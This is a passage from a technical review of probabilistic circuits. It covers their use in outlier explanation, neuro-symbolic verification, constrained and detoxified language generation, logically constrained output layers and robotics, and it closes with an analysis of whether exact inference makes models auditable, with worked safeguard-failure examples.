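Credal methods also apply to Bayesian networks whose probability tables are uncertain, but exact inference works well only when these networks are small or specially structured. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (2022) describes a method that translates such problems into circuits and relaxes some of the constraints on the weights. The relaxation makes the problem tractable and still gives guaranteed bounds.

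### Explaining an outlier by its marginals

If a row of data has a low density, a user may want to know which features make it unusual. Lüdtke, Bartelt and Stuckenschmidt (2023), in *Outlier Explanation via Sum-Product Networks*, look for a small set of features D whose marginal density p(x_D) is especially low. Earlier search methods had to run a separate outlier detector for each set of features. An SPN is trained once and then gives each marginal in one upward pass, as long as it is smooth and decomposable.

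There are 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets of n features, so Lüdtke and colleagues used greedy searches. Forward search starts with single features and adds more, keeping the ten best sets at each size. It can miss features that are unusual only in combination. In the earlier eight-row example, A and B always agree, so a row with A = 1 and B = 0 is impossible even though each value alone has a probability of 0.5. Backward search starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal leaves the lowest density. In both searches, a large drop in log-density from one set size to the next determines how many features to report.

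They tested the searches on 21 synthetic datasets in which each outlier was unusual only in a known combination of two to five features. The table gives average F1 scores, where an explanation that names exactly the right features scores 1. ATON is a neural network for explaining outliers, and COIN trains classifiers to separate each outlier from nearby normal data.

| Features in dataset | SPN, forward | SPN, backward | ATON | COIN |
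|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.933 |
| 50 | 0.351 | 0.682 | 0.300 | 0.227 |
| 100 | 0.267 | 0.611 | 0.154 | 0.118 |

Backward search was much better with many features. On nine real datasets reduced to at most ten dimensions, forward search had the highest average score, 0.641, compared with 0.609 for ATON and 0.557 for backward search. The real data had no known explanations, so these scores measure agreement with answers taken from three other outlier detectors.

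Each marginal density is exact for the learned SPN, but a greedy search does not guarantee the best set of features. Densities also depend on units, so changing a measurement from centimetres to millimetres divides its density by ten. A fair comparison therefore needs a common scale. In a breast cancer dataset, the method selected the texture of the cell nuclei for one sample and their shape for another. A doctor can learn from this what is statistically unusual about each sample under the model, but not what caused the disease.

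### Neural networks joined to circuits

Circuits can also form part of a larger system. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) study systems in which neural networks recognise objects in an image and a circuit uses their output probabilities to reason. The circuit comes from logical rules rather than data. They aim to prove that no change of up to ε in any pixel can alter the system's conclusion.

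One of their systems has two rules for a self-driving car: brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and either brake or accelerate but not both. If the networks give probabilities a for accelerating, b = 1 − a for braking, r for a red light and c for a car in front, the circuit computes the probability that the rules hold as

b + a · (1 − r) · (1 − c).

With a = 0.3, r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, this is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.724. The system passes for a given image if the probability stays above 0.5 for every allowed change.

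Verification begins by bounding the outputs of the neural networks. Finding the exact range of these outputs is NP-hard, so practical methods use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and carries these limits through every layer. The resulting ranges always contain the true ones but can be much wider.

The next step is to compute the range of the circuit's output from the ranges of its input probabilities. The extreme values occur when every input is at one of its limits, so an exact method may have to check 2^n combinations for n inputs. Computing the output range is NP-hard even after the rules have been converted into a circuit. The circuit's ability to compute marginals quickly does not help, because the input probabilities are known only as ranges.

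Carrying the intervals through the circuit as well is fast but loosens the result further. Suppose r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, while a ranges from 0.30 to 0.54 and b from 0.46 to 0.70. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest a with the lowest b and gives a lower bound of 0.46 + 0.30 × 0.08 = 0.484, which is too low to prove safety. But a and b must add up to 1, so the true minimum is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.08 = 0.503, and the system passes.

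Manginas and colleagues measured this trade-off on a task where a neural network reads several handwritten digits and a circuit computes the probability of each possible sum. They compared a method that used intervals for both the network and the circuit with a hybrid that used intervals for the network and an exact solver for the circuit. The table gives the percentage of cases each method proved robust at ε = 0.001.

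| Digits added | Hybrid | Intervals throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60 | 90.60 |
| 3 | 86.17 | 86.11 |
| 4 | 81.33 | 81.21 |
| 5 | 78.31 | 76.67 |

The exact solver proved robustness in slightly more cases but took far longer than the interval method. The hybrid finished no cases in 72 hours at ε = 0.01 with five or six digits, although its solver could use up to 1,024 processor threads. The interval method finished every experiment on one thread. Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks, needed 314 seconds per image for the digit-reading network alone.

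In the driving experiment, the circuit was small and the neural networks were much larger, so the networks accounted for most of the computation and most of the looseness in the bounds. Using exact bounds for the circuit gave almost the same results. The data were 3,143 frames from dashboard cameras, with a fifth used for testing, and verification took about 0.09 seconds per frame.

| Largest pixel change ε | Frames proved robust (%) |
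|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82 |
| 0.0001 | 82.64 |
| 0.0005 | 6.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step of brightness in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, four times the largest change tested. A proof can fail because the bounds are too loose, even when the system is safe. Manginas and colleagues expect that tighter bounds and training methods designed for verification will allow proofs that cover larger changes.

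Unlike most of the guarantees above, this one needs no model of how likely different images are, and it covers every allowed change to a particular frame. But it concerns only whether the networks' outputs are consistent with each other, not whether they match what is on the road. If the detector misses a red light and gives r = 0.05 and c = 0.05, the car can accelerate with a = 0.9 and the rules still hold with probability 0.91.

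## Reports from use in language generation, constrained prediction and robotics

Researchers often use a circuit inside a larger system, alongside a language model, an image classifier or a set of sensors, to compute a probability that the other parts cannot compute efficiently. They tested the language and prediction systems below on benchmark datasets and the drone system in simulation. None of the reports describes a deployed product.

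### Steering a language model one token at a time

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. This makes it hard to impose rules about the finished text. If a sentence must end with "in the park", the right choice of the next token depends on how likely each option is to lead to that ending. With 20 tokens left and a vocabulary of 50,000, a direct calculation would sum over about 10^94 continuations.

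A circuit can compute such a sum efficiently, although circuits predict text less well than Transformers, partly because they average probabilities. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, therefore combined the two in a method called GeLaTo. The circuit is a hidden Markov model (HMM), which guides the Transformer:

1. Draw many texts from the language model and train the HMM on them.
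2. For each candidate for the next token, use the HMM to compute the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint.
3. Multiply this by the language model's probability for the token.
4. Rescale the products so that they add up to 1, and choose the next token from the result.

Suppose the language model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the HMM gives them a 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of satisfying the constraint. The products are 0.06 and 0.36. Dividing each by their sum, 0.42, gives 0.14 and 0.86, so the second token is six times as likely as the first.

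This would be Bayes' rule if both factors came from the same model. Van den Broeck (2026), in *Weighted Model Counting Problems in the Context of LLMs*, calls mixing the two models "abusing Bayes rule". The constraint probability is exact for the HMM but only approximate for the language model. If the language model's own probabilities of satisfying the constraint were 0.3 and 0.6, the correct result would be 0.43 and 0.57.

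If the HMM approximates the language model poorly, the text can be clumsy but will still satisfy the constraint. When no continuation of a token satisfies the constraint, the HMM gives that token a chance of exactly 0, so the product with the language model's probability is also 0. Zhang and colleagues found that text quality rose as the HMM matched the language model more closely.

### Keywords, lengths and other hard constraints

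Zhang and colleagues tested GeLaTo on CommonGen, a benchmark that asks for a natural sentence containing three to five given words in any order. They used GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, and an HMM with 4,096 hidden states. After they also trained GPT-2 on the task, every GeLaTo sentence contained all the words, compared with 97.9% for the search method A\*esque. GeLaTo's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written sentences, was 34.1, against 28.2 for A\*esque.

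Human raters saw a smaller difference between GeLaTo and NADO, which trains a neural network to estimate the constraint probability. They scored GeLaTo slightly higher overall (2.60 against 2.54) but slightly lower for quality (2.70 against 2.73). At its best setting, GeLaTo took 128 seconds to generate a sentence with five required words, while GPT-2 alone took 34 seconds with the same search width.

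GeLaTo's algorithm handles only keyword constraints. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) presents its successor, Ctrl-G, which accepts any constraint that a finite automaton can check. An automaton reads a text one token at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. To check for the phrase "gets cold", it needs three states: A at the start, B if the last word was "gets", and C once the phrase is complete. The text passes if the automaton ends in C.

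Ctrl-G computes the chance of success from every pair of hidden state z and automaton state s, working backwards from the end of the text:

P(success | z, s) = Σ_z′ P(z′ | z) · Σ_x P(x | z′) · P(success | z′, s′)

Here x is the next token, z′ is the next hidden state, and s′ is the state the automaton enters after reading x. At the end of the text, the probability is 1 in an accepting state such as C and 0 in any other. For n tokens, an automaton with m edges and an HMM with h hidden states, the computation takes time proportional to n·m·h², so doubling the number of hidden states quadruples the time.

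Some simpler tools only block tokens that would make the constraint impossible. When asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", one such tool attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment. Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park", because it also favours tokens that make the ending likely.

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired TULU2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with an HMM that had 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters. The task was to continue a story or fill a gap in one, sometimes with required phrases, a required length or both. Raters scored the text from 1 to 5 without knowing the constraints. The table shows averages over the settings.

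| Task and measure | Ctrl-G | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation: quality | 4.08 | 4.40 | 4.38 |
| Continuation: constraints satisfied | 100% | 57% | 43% |
| Continuation: satisfied and rated above 3 | 92% | 56% | 43% |
| Insertion: quality | 3.67 | 3.44 | 2.27 |
| Insertion: constraints satisfied | 100% | 36% | 29% |
| Insertion: satisfied and rated above 3 | 79% | 24% | 2% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations but often failed to follow the instructions. Both GPT models are long out of date, so the table does not show how large the gap would be today. Ctrl-G's guarantee does not depend on that comparison, but it covers only what the automaton checks. Van den Broeck shows two Ctrl-G sentences containing "frisbee", "caught" and "dog" in that order, one of which is "A pair of frisbee players are caught in a dog fight."

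A mathematics experiment shows the same limit. TULU2 failed to use all the numbers in the question on 293 of 1,319 school problems. When Ctrl-G forced it to mention them all, accuracy on those problems rose from 24.9% to 28.3%, so most of the answers were still wrong.

### Toxicity and other soft attributes

An automaton can check whether a text contains a forbidden word, but a soft attribute such as toxicity can only be estimated with a classifier. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no constraint with a classifier's probability that the finished text is non-toxic, and uses the HMM to average this probability over all continuations.

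The average is tractable only for a simple classifier. TRACE gives each token x_i a weight w(x_i) between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights:

P(non-toxic | text) = Π_i w(x_i)

Suppose each of the ten remaining tokens independently has a 10% chance of being an insult with weight 0.2, and otherwise has weight 1. Each token's expected weight is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, so the expected product of all ten weights is 0.92^10, or about 0.43. In an HMM, the tokens are independent only given the hidden states, so TRACE computes the expectation for each hidden state in a backward pass.

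Such a classifier ignores word order. Because no weight exceeds 1, adding the word "not" can never lower its estimate of a text's toxicity. Weng and colleagues measured its cross-entropy loss against the scores it was trained to reproduce as 0.386 (lower is better), compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier.

TRACE was tested on RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of sentence openings that can lead to toxic text. Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, scored 25 generated continuations of each opening. The second column of the table gives the score of the most toxic continuation, averaged over openings, and the third gives the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. Perplexity is a rough measure of fluency (lower usually means more fluent), and the last column measures variety. DPO retrains the language model itself on pairs of better and worse texts.

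| System | Worst toxicity | Any toxic text | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| with DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.59 | 0.76 |
| with TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.51 | 0.87 |
| with TRACE, stronger setting | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.83 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.359 | 23% | 15.75 | 0.86 |
| with DPO | 0.222 | 6% | 14.39 | 0.74 |
| with TRACE | 0.189 | 2% | 17.68 | 0.86 |

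TRACE reduced toxicity about as much as DPO on GPT-2 and more on Gemma, with less loss of variety. It made generation about 10% slower. For GPT-2, sampling the texts took 18 hours and training the HMM took 2 hours on one GPU, but both steps are needed only once per language model. Fitting a classifier for a new attribute took about ten seconds.

The toxicity scores probably overstate TRACE's benefit, because Perspective supplied both the training targets for its classifier and the test scores. The improvement was smaller when GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs instead. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is non-toxic, Gemma scored 4.39 alone, 4.65 with DPO and 4.69 with TRACE.

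TRACE can combine two attributes by multiplying their weights. With classifiers for both political and non-toxic text, the average political score of GPT-2's output rose from 0.169 to 0.344, while the worst-toxicity score fell to 0.190. TRACE does not guarantee either attribute. Ctrl-G could guarantee that a list of offensive words never appears, but a text can be toxic without containing any of them.

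### Writing several tokens at once

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several of them at each step. This can be faster than writing one token at a time, but the model chooses the tokens within a step independently. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of completing "He is from" with two words. If "San Diego" and "New York" are equally likely, each first word and each second word has a probability of 0.5. Choosing them independently produces "San York" or "New Diego" half the time.

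Their method, CoDD, multiplies the independent predictions by a circuit that has learned which tokens go together. Suppose the circuit gives each real city a probability of 0.49 and each mixture 0.01. The independent predictions give all four pairs 0.25, so after rescaling, the mixtures have a combined probability of 2%. Rescaling requires a sum over all possible sequences, which the circuit computes in one upward pass, with each leaf averaging the neural network's predictions for its position.

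The circuit was an HMM with 1,024 hidden states, and training it took about three GPU hours with the language model frozen. Li and colleagues tested it on two diffusion models, LLaDA with 8 billion parameters and Dream with 7 billion. The table shows accuracy on selected benchmarks. Within each comparison, the rule for choosing which blanks to fill is the same.

| Model and benchmark | Steps | Without circuit | With circuit |
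|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, competition mathematics (MATH500) | 256 | 36.0% | 41.0% |
| LLaDA, programming (MBPP) | 256 | 34.8% | 34.0% |
| LLaDA, programming (MBPP) | 128 | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Dream, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 256 | 71.3% | 74.8% |
| Dream, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 64 | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| Dream, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 64 | 8.0% | 10.9% |

On school mathematics, Dream gained most from the circuit with few steps, when the model has to fill in many blanks at once. But the choice of which blanks to fill can matter more than the circuit. On the science questions with 64 steps, Dream scored 26.1% without the circuit when it used a different rule for choosing blanks, more than twice its score with the circuit. The circuit added 4% to 5% to Dream's running time and 3% to 13% to LLaDA's.

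CoDD does not use exact inference throughout. The circuit made predictions worse when at least 80% of the tokens were blank, so Li and colleagues used it only when the share of blank tokens was below a threshold. They also approximated a standard step in text generation, sharpening the distribution towards its most probable sequences, because doing this exactly is #P-hard for the circuit.

### Output layers that exclude forbidden answers

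Constraints also matter when a neural network predicts many labels at once. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, added logical requirements to a dataset of driving videos, such as the requirement that a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time. According to *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023), the dataset has 243 such requirements, and more than 90% of the predictions from six leading models of the time violated them.

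One remedy, called semantic loss, penalizes a network during training for giving probability to forbidden outputs. This reduces violations but does not rule them out. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, instead replaced the network's last layer with the product of two circuits:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

The circuit q gives a probability to each combination of labels y, with weights that the neural network sets for each input x. The circuit c is 1 if the labels satisfy the rules and 0 otherwise, so a forbidden combination always has a final probability of exactly zero. Z(x) is the sum of q times c over all combinations of labels, which is tractable if the two circuits are compatible.

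Suppose q treats the two lights as independent, with a 0.6 chance of red and a 0.5 chance of green. It then gives "both" a probability of 0.3, "red only" 0.3, "green only" 0.2 and "neither" 0.2. Multiplying by c removes "both" and leaves a total of 0.7. Dividing by that total makes the other three 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29. Independent outputs alone could not represent this result, because they could rule out "both" only by giving either red or green a probability of zero, even when the image leaves it unclear which light is on.

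In the main route-planning test, a network sees a map from the video game Warcraft and predicts the cheapest path between opposite corners. The map is a 12-by-12 grid, so there are 2^144 ways to mark its squares, but only about 10^10 of them form valid paths. Vergari (2024), in *logically-consistent deep learning via probabilistic circuits*, gives these results for ResNet-18, a standard image network:

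| Last layer or training method | Exact path | Labels correct | Valid path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs | 55.0% | 97.7% | 56.9% |
| Semantic loss | 59.4% | 97.7% | 61.2% |
| Circuit layer | 78.2% | 96.3% | 100% |

The circuit layer predicted the right path much more often, even though it labelled slightly fewer squares correctly. This is probably because one wrong square can break a path, while a valid path may differ from the right one in many squares. The guarantee does not cover path cost. On one map, the layer predicted a path with a cost of 45.09 when the lowest possible was 39.31.

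The rules must first fit into a circuit of manageable size. *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2023) reports that circuit methods do not scale to large path-finding, matching and Sudoku problems. A standard Sudoku grid has about 6.6 × 10^21 valid solutions.

*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) extends the approach to continuous variables. One test used recorded movements from the Stanford drone dataset, with off-limits areas marked by hand on the aerial maps. Networks with the constraint layer assigned those areas zero probability. Networks that predicted Gaussian mixtures put about 15% to 17% of their probability there and assigned lower likelihood to the recorded movements.

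A system can satisfy a rule while mislabelling what it sees. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, discuss a car trained to stop for red lights and pedestrians. The network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, since the car must stop for both. If developers reuse the network's labels in an emergency vehicle that is allowed to cross red lights, the vehicle may fail to stop for pedestrians even though it follows its rules exactly.

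### Sensors that update at different rates

Robots have to repeat such calculations as new data arrive. A drone's position changes constantly and the weather changes slowly, but ordinary circuit software re-evaluates the whole circuit after any change. *Reactive Knowledge Representation and Asynchronous Reasoning* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2026) introduced Reactive Circuits, which store intermediate results and recompute only the parts that depend on the new data.

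In one of their examples, a system computes

P(d) = P(a)·P(b)·P(not c) + P(not a)·P(b)·P(c).

This calculation takes four multiplications and one addition. Suppose P(a) changes five times a second, and P(b) and P(c) once a second each. Recomputing everything after each of the seven changes takes 35 operations a second. If the system stores P(b)·P(not c) and P(b)·P(c), a change in P(a) needs only three operations, and the total falls to 25 a second. A Reactive Circuit estimates how often each input changes and rearranges itself when those rates shift. The result stays the same because the rearrangement uses only the distributive law.

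The user can also set a threshold below which the circuit ignores a change in an input. This saves computation, but the answer is then exact only for slightly outdated inputs.

Kohaut and colleagues tested the method with seven drones in AirSim, a physics simulator. The circuit continually computed the probability that at least two drones were less than 25 metres apart. It ran several orders of magnitude faster than a baseline that recomputed the full formula after every change, but used more memory.

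That baseline was unusually slow. Seven drones form 21 pairs, and the formula had a separate term for each of the 2^21 − 1 combinations of pairs that could be too close, or about two million terms. The calculation treats the pairs as independent, so the same probability is

1 − Π_i (1 − p_i),

where p_i is the probability that pair i is too close. This takes about 40 operations. The experiment shows that Reactive Circuits can avoid a great deal of repeated work, but not that they would be much faster than a well-compiled circuit.

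The independence assumption can also make the answer wrong, because an error in one drone's estimated position affects its distances to all six others. If two pairs each have a 10% chance of being too close, the formula gives a 19% chance that at least one is, but the true chance is 10% if they are always too close at the same times. The simulation measured speed and how well the circuit adapted to changing update rates, not whether its warnings were accurate.

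## Does exact inference make a model auditable?

Advocates of probabilistic circuits often give exact inference as a reason to use them for important decisions. As a case for auditing, the argument has four steps:

1. An SPN represents a full joint distribution, so it defines an answer to any question about the probabilities of its variables.
2. After training, an auditor can ask questions that the developers never considered.
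3. The answers contain no approximation error.
4. If an answer is wrong, the fault must lie in the model, where the auditor can find it and trace its source.

Peharz favours modelling the full joint distribution, arguing that an ordinary neural network learns only one or a few reasoning tasks. Choi wants a common framework for studying privacy, fairness and explanations, and so calls for models that can answer unforeseen questions. In a tutorial at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Choi and colleagues argued for exact inference, writing that in sensitive areas such as health care, "approximations without guarantees would make the decision making process brittle".

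Step 4 is an inference from the other three steps. Choi comes closest to it with the example of a loan system that may be biased against one gender. To compare the average decision for each gender, an auditor must know how the features used in the decision are distributed within each gender.

### What an auditor has to do

An audit examines evidence about whether a system meets stated requirements. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, define auditing more narrowly, as a technical capability: the system's design must let people inspect, verify and correct its internal reasoning. Both definitions cover tasks that are easy to confuse:

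- Checking an answer means confirming that it follows from the model.
- Understanding the model means knowing what its parts represent and why they produce that answer.
- Validating the model means comparing it with the world.

Exact inference takes care of checking, provided that the software is correct. Finding and tracing failures also takes understanding and validation.

### Two safeguards that fail together

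Suppose a chemical plant has two safeguards, an automatic valve and an alarm that calls an operator. Each fails in 1% of emergencies. They share a power supply, so they fail together in 0.5% of emergencies.

A model that joins the two failures with a product node treats them as independent, so it gives a joint failure a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The calculation is exact, but the result is 50 times lower than the true probability of 0.5%. Across 100,000 emergencies at similar plants, the model predicts 10 joint failures, while the true expected number is 500.

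A learning algorithm could easily produce this model. With 200 records, the chance that none of them contains a joint failure is 0.995^200, or about 37%. Even if the records contain one joint failure, one failure of each safeguard alone and 197 emergencies with no failure, the G-test statistic is only 7.1. This is below both LearnSPN's looser threshold of 10.1 and its stricter one of 15.1, so the algorithm would still separate the two variables.

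An auditor can use the model to calculate how likely the alarm is to fail if the valve has failed. The model gives 1%, but the true figure is 50%. An engineer who knows that the alarm and valve share a power supply would reject the 1% at once. The ability to run new queries is an advantage here, because the separate failure rates for each safeguard didn't show that the model assumed independence. But recognising the error still requires knowing about the power supply.

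An auditor who has only the 200 records may have no grounds for objecting to the model's joint failure rate of 0.01%. If the records contain no joint failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is 1.5%. This is 150 times the model's figure, so the records neither confirm nor contradict it.

An approximate answer from a better model would be more useful here. An estimate of the joint failure rate from 10,000 samples of the correct joint distribution has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points, while the exact answer from the wrong model is off by 0.49 percentage points.

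Exact predictions do make a model easier to refute as more data arrive. Over 1,000 emergencies, the independent model gives less than a 0.5% chance of two or more joint failures, but the true chance is 96%. Monitoring would probably expose the model's error, but only after both safeguards had failed together at least twice.

| Task | Question about the safeguards | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
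| Checking the answer | Does the model imply 0.01%? | the model and an exact algorithm |
| Understanding the model | Why does it imply 0.01%? | a readable structure, here one product node |
| Validating the model | How often do both safeguards fail? | more records, or knowledge of the plant |

### New questions and consistent answers

An auditor can get exact answers to new questions about any marginal or conditional probability over the model's variables. Whether the auditor can answer other questions depends on the developers' choices. For example, if the network is not deterministic, there is no efficient general method for finding its most probable failure scenario. The auditor also cannot ask about anything the model leaves out. If it has no variable for the power supply, the auditor cannot compute the probability that both safeguards fail in a power cut.

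Choosing which queries to run can take much longer than running them. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each observed as yes or no or left unobserved, there are 3^20 possible sets of evidence, or about 3.5 billion. Computing all their probabilities at a millisecond each would take about 40 days. The exact search for discrimination patterns skips some of these cases, but it has only handled small circuits, so an auditor of a large network has to guess where the problems are.

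Exact answers from a sum-product network are at least consistent with one another, because they all come from a single distribution. Separate predictors can contradict each other. For example, if one gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and another gives no rain a probability of 0.5, someone who treats these as fair prices would pay 1.10 for two bets that together always pay 1.

Statisticians call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Peharz uses the argument to support probabilistic reasoning, but notes that it is only a sanity check on a betting strategy and does not show that the strategy is good. The independent model of the safeguards passes this check, so an auditor will never find a contradiction among its answers.

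### How much exactness is worth

Approximate methods can also come with guarantees. For a model that allows independent sampling, about 18,400 samples are enough to estimate the probability of any chosen event to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The objection in the 2022 tutorial applies only to approximations without guarantees.

Exact inference is most valuable for rare failures. An error of one percentage point is acceptable when estimating the probability of a common event, but too large for a rare one. Estimating a probability of one in a million by sampling, with a relative standard error of 10%, takes about 100 million samples, whereas an SPN computes the probability in one upward pass. Sampling is even harder when the auditor wants a probability given rare evidence, because few samples match the evidence.

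A learned model has the least data on rare failures. A network trained on 10,000 rows, none of which contains a particular failure, can still compute a probability of one in a million for it, to many decimal places. Smoothing and the chosen structure then largely determine that number. Exact inference rules out approximation error as the cause of a wrong answer, but the error could still come from the structure, the weights, the leaf distributions, the training data or the choice of variables.

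### Named nodes and real things

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the common view that models built from logic or probability are easier to understand than neural networks. His Alignment Forum post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, uses the example of a well-known causal diagram in which the season influences both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery.

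The names of the diagram's nodes make it look easy to interpret, but the mathematics does not use them. The same structure and code could describe how the season and other things affect someone's sleep and productivity. Replacing the names with random strings would make the model look much less clear without changing its content. Wentworth argues that interpretability is the problem of matching parts of a model to things in the world. On this view, checking that a node labelled "tree" reliably represents trees is no easier than checking that a neuron does. He adds that a name can do harm, because it makes people think they know what the node represents.

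Several commenters accepted part of this but objected to the title. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a probabilistic model may need far fewer unlabelled parameters for the same task. A model with 5 such parameters is clearly easier to interpret than one with 5,000, but people can't understand a model with a trillion any more than one with a quadrillion. Byrnes would have preferred a title saying that logical and probabilistic systems can also be "giant inscrutable messes".

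Another commenter argued that any structure that limits how a system computes its outputs reduces what people have to inspect. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out Bayesian inference on some large probability model, this would be major progress in understanding the network, even if the probability model remained obscure. Someone who uses an explicit probability model starts with that knowledge. A reply defending the post partly accepted this, but noted that a Bayesian network and a neural network are both circuits when one compares the models themselves.

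Another objection was that the supposedly clearer systems are clearer because people designed them, so the advantage may disappear when an algorithm learns the systems from data. People can also understand a neural network if they choose the meaning of every neuron and set the weights by hand.

A commenter who works on probabilistic programming, in which people write probability models as computer programs, was more hopeful. Modellers in that field usually choose building blocks that have a human meaning, and the resulting models can be learned. The commenter was replying to a suggestion, which Byrnes attributes to Gwern, that "any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful", and named large hand-built models that are both, including an epidemic simulator and the software that renders Pixar's films. Byrnes called the suggestion an exaggeration, but expected interpretability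 to fail in a learned model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated than today's small examples.

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* disputes the common view that people should build machine-learning systems from other components because the large matrices in deep learning are unintelligible.

SPNs fall between the cases in this debate. An auditor knows in advance that each node in an SPN computes a probability distribution over a known set of variables, but has no such knowledge about a neuron. The leaves also have names that come from the data, such as "fever". These names can mislead, since a column headed "reoffended" includes only the offences that the authorities detected. The internal sum nodes usually have no names.

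### Hidden states with no fixed meaning

In the clinic's network, the latent variable behind a sum node has a clear meaning because the data record infection status. When the data do not record the variable, several different hidden states may explain them equally well, so it may be a mistake to treat the variable as an explanation.

The two safeguards provide an example. Both networks below have a sum node with two children, and within each child the failures are independent.

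| | Shock network | Stress network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | an event disables both safeguards | a condition weakens both safeguards |
| Share of emergencies in that state | 0.497% | 2% |
| Failure rate of each safeguard in that state | 100% | 50% |
| Failure rate of each safeguard otherwise | 0.505% | 0% |

Both networks give the two safeguards, the valve and the alarm, a failure rate of 1% each and a 0.5% rate of failing together. They therefore give the same answer to every question about those two variables, and more records of them alone cannot show which network is right.

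Suppose that the valve fails, the alarm works, and an auditor traces the failure through the network. Exact inference gives the hidden state a probability of 0 in the shock network, because a shock would have disabled the alarm too, and 1 in the stress network, because safeguards never fail without stress. The networks also differ on what would happen if a repair eliminated the hidden state. According to the shock network, each safeguard would still fail in 0.505% of emergencies, while according to the stress network, neither would ever fail.

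Measuring a third safeguard can help. If its failures are also independent of the others' within each hidden state, the data generally determine a two-state model, apart from the names of the states. But this assumes that there are only two states and that they account for all the dependence between failures. A large network has thousands of hidden choices, and training it from a different starting point may arrange them differently.

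The same difficulty affects a method that Choi recommends for biased data. The method treats the recorded labels as distorted versions of hidden, fair labels, and learns the distortion that best explains the data. Suppose lenders approved 60% of applicants in one group and 40% in another. The gap could come entirely from biased decisions or entirely from a difference in the fair rates. The approval rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so what counts as "fair" depends on the modeller's assumptions.

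Supporters of SPNs can reasonably reply that an auditor can restrict questions to observed variables, for which the shock and stress networks give the same answers. They can also reply that developers can use a selective network that branches on observed variables, so each branch has a definite meaning, such as "valve failed" or "valve worked". This makes the calculation easier to follow, but it doesn't show that the valve's failure causes the alarm to fail, because a network that branches on the alarm can represent the same distribution.

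### Size and neural preprocessing

According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), people may call a model transparent because its training algorithm converges to a unique solution, because they can tell what each parameter represents, or because a person can examine the whole model at once. SPNs do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. Fitting the weights of a fixed deterministic structure normally has a unique solution, but in other networks expectation maximization can reach different weights from different starting points.

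Most learned networks are too large for a person to examine as a whole. LearnSPN's network for the Audio benchmark has 70,036 edges, so reading them at one per second would take over 19 hours. The circuit in Ctrl-G has about 2 billion parameters, which would take about 63 years to read at the same rate. The reader would also have to remember how the parts interact.

An auditor can query an SPN instead of reading it. Lipton distinguishes transparency from post-hoc interpretation, which explains a prediction without necessarily showing how the model works. Popular post-hoc methods for neural networks, such as LIME, fit a simpler model around one prediction, and Guo and colleagues warn that this simpler model may not reflect how the original model reaches its prediction. A marginal from an SPN avoids this problem because it is computed from the SPN itself. It accurately summarizes what the model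 implies, but doesn't explain why training produced the model's weights.

This advantage shrinks when a neural network prepares the inputs. Suppose the clinic uses one to read photographs of rapid tests. If the network reads a negative test as positive, the SPN gives a 67% chance of infection, while the correct reading would give 1.2%. Checking the SPN will not reveal the misreading, because its calculation is correct for the input it received.

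Developers can add the reader's errors to the model. If it reports a positive result for 95% of positive tests and 5% of negative ones, the chance of infection after a reported positive is

(0.95 × 0.09 + 0.05 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.135 + 0.05 × 0.865) = 0.0860/0.1715,

or about 50%. This is a better answer than 67%, provided that the error rates still hold with a new camera or another brand of test. An auditor can also correct a misread result by hand and run the SPN again.

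### Auditing in current practice

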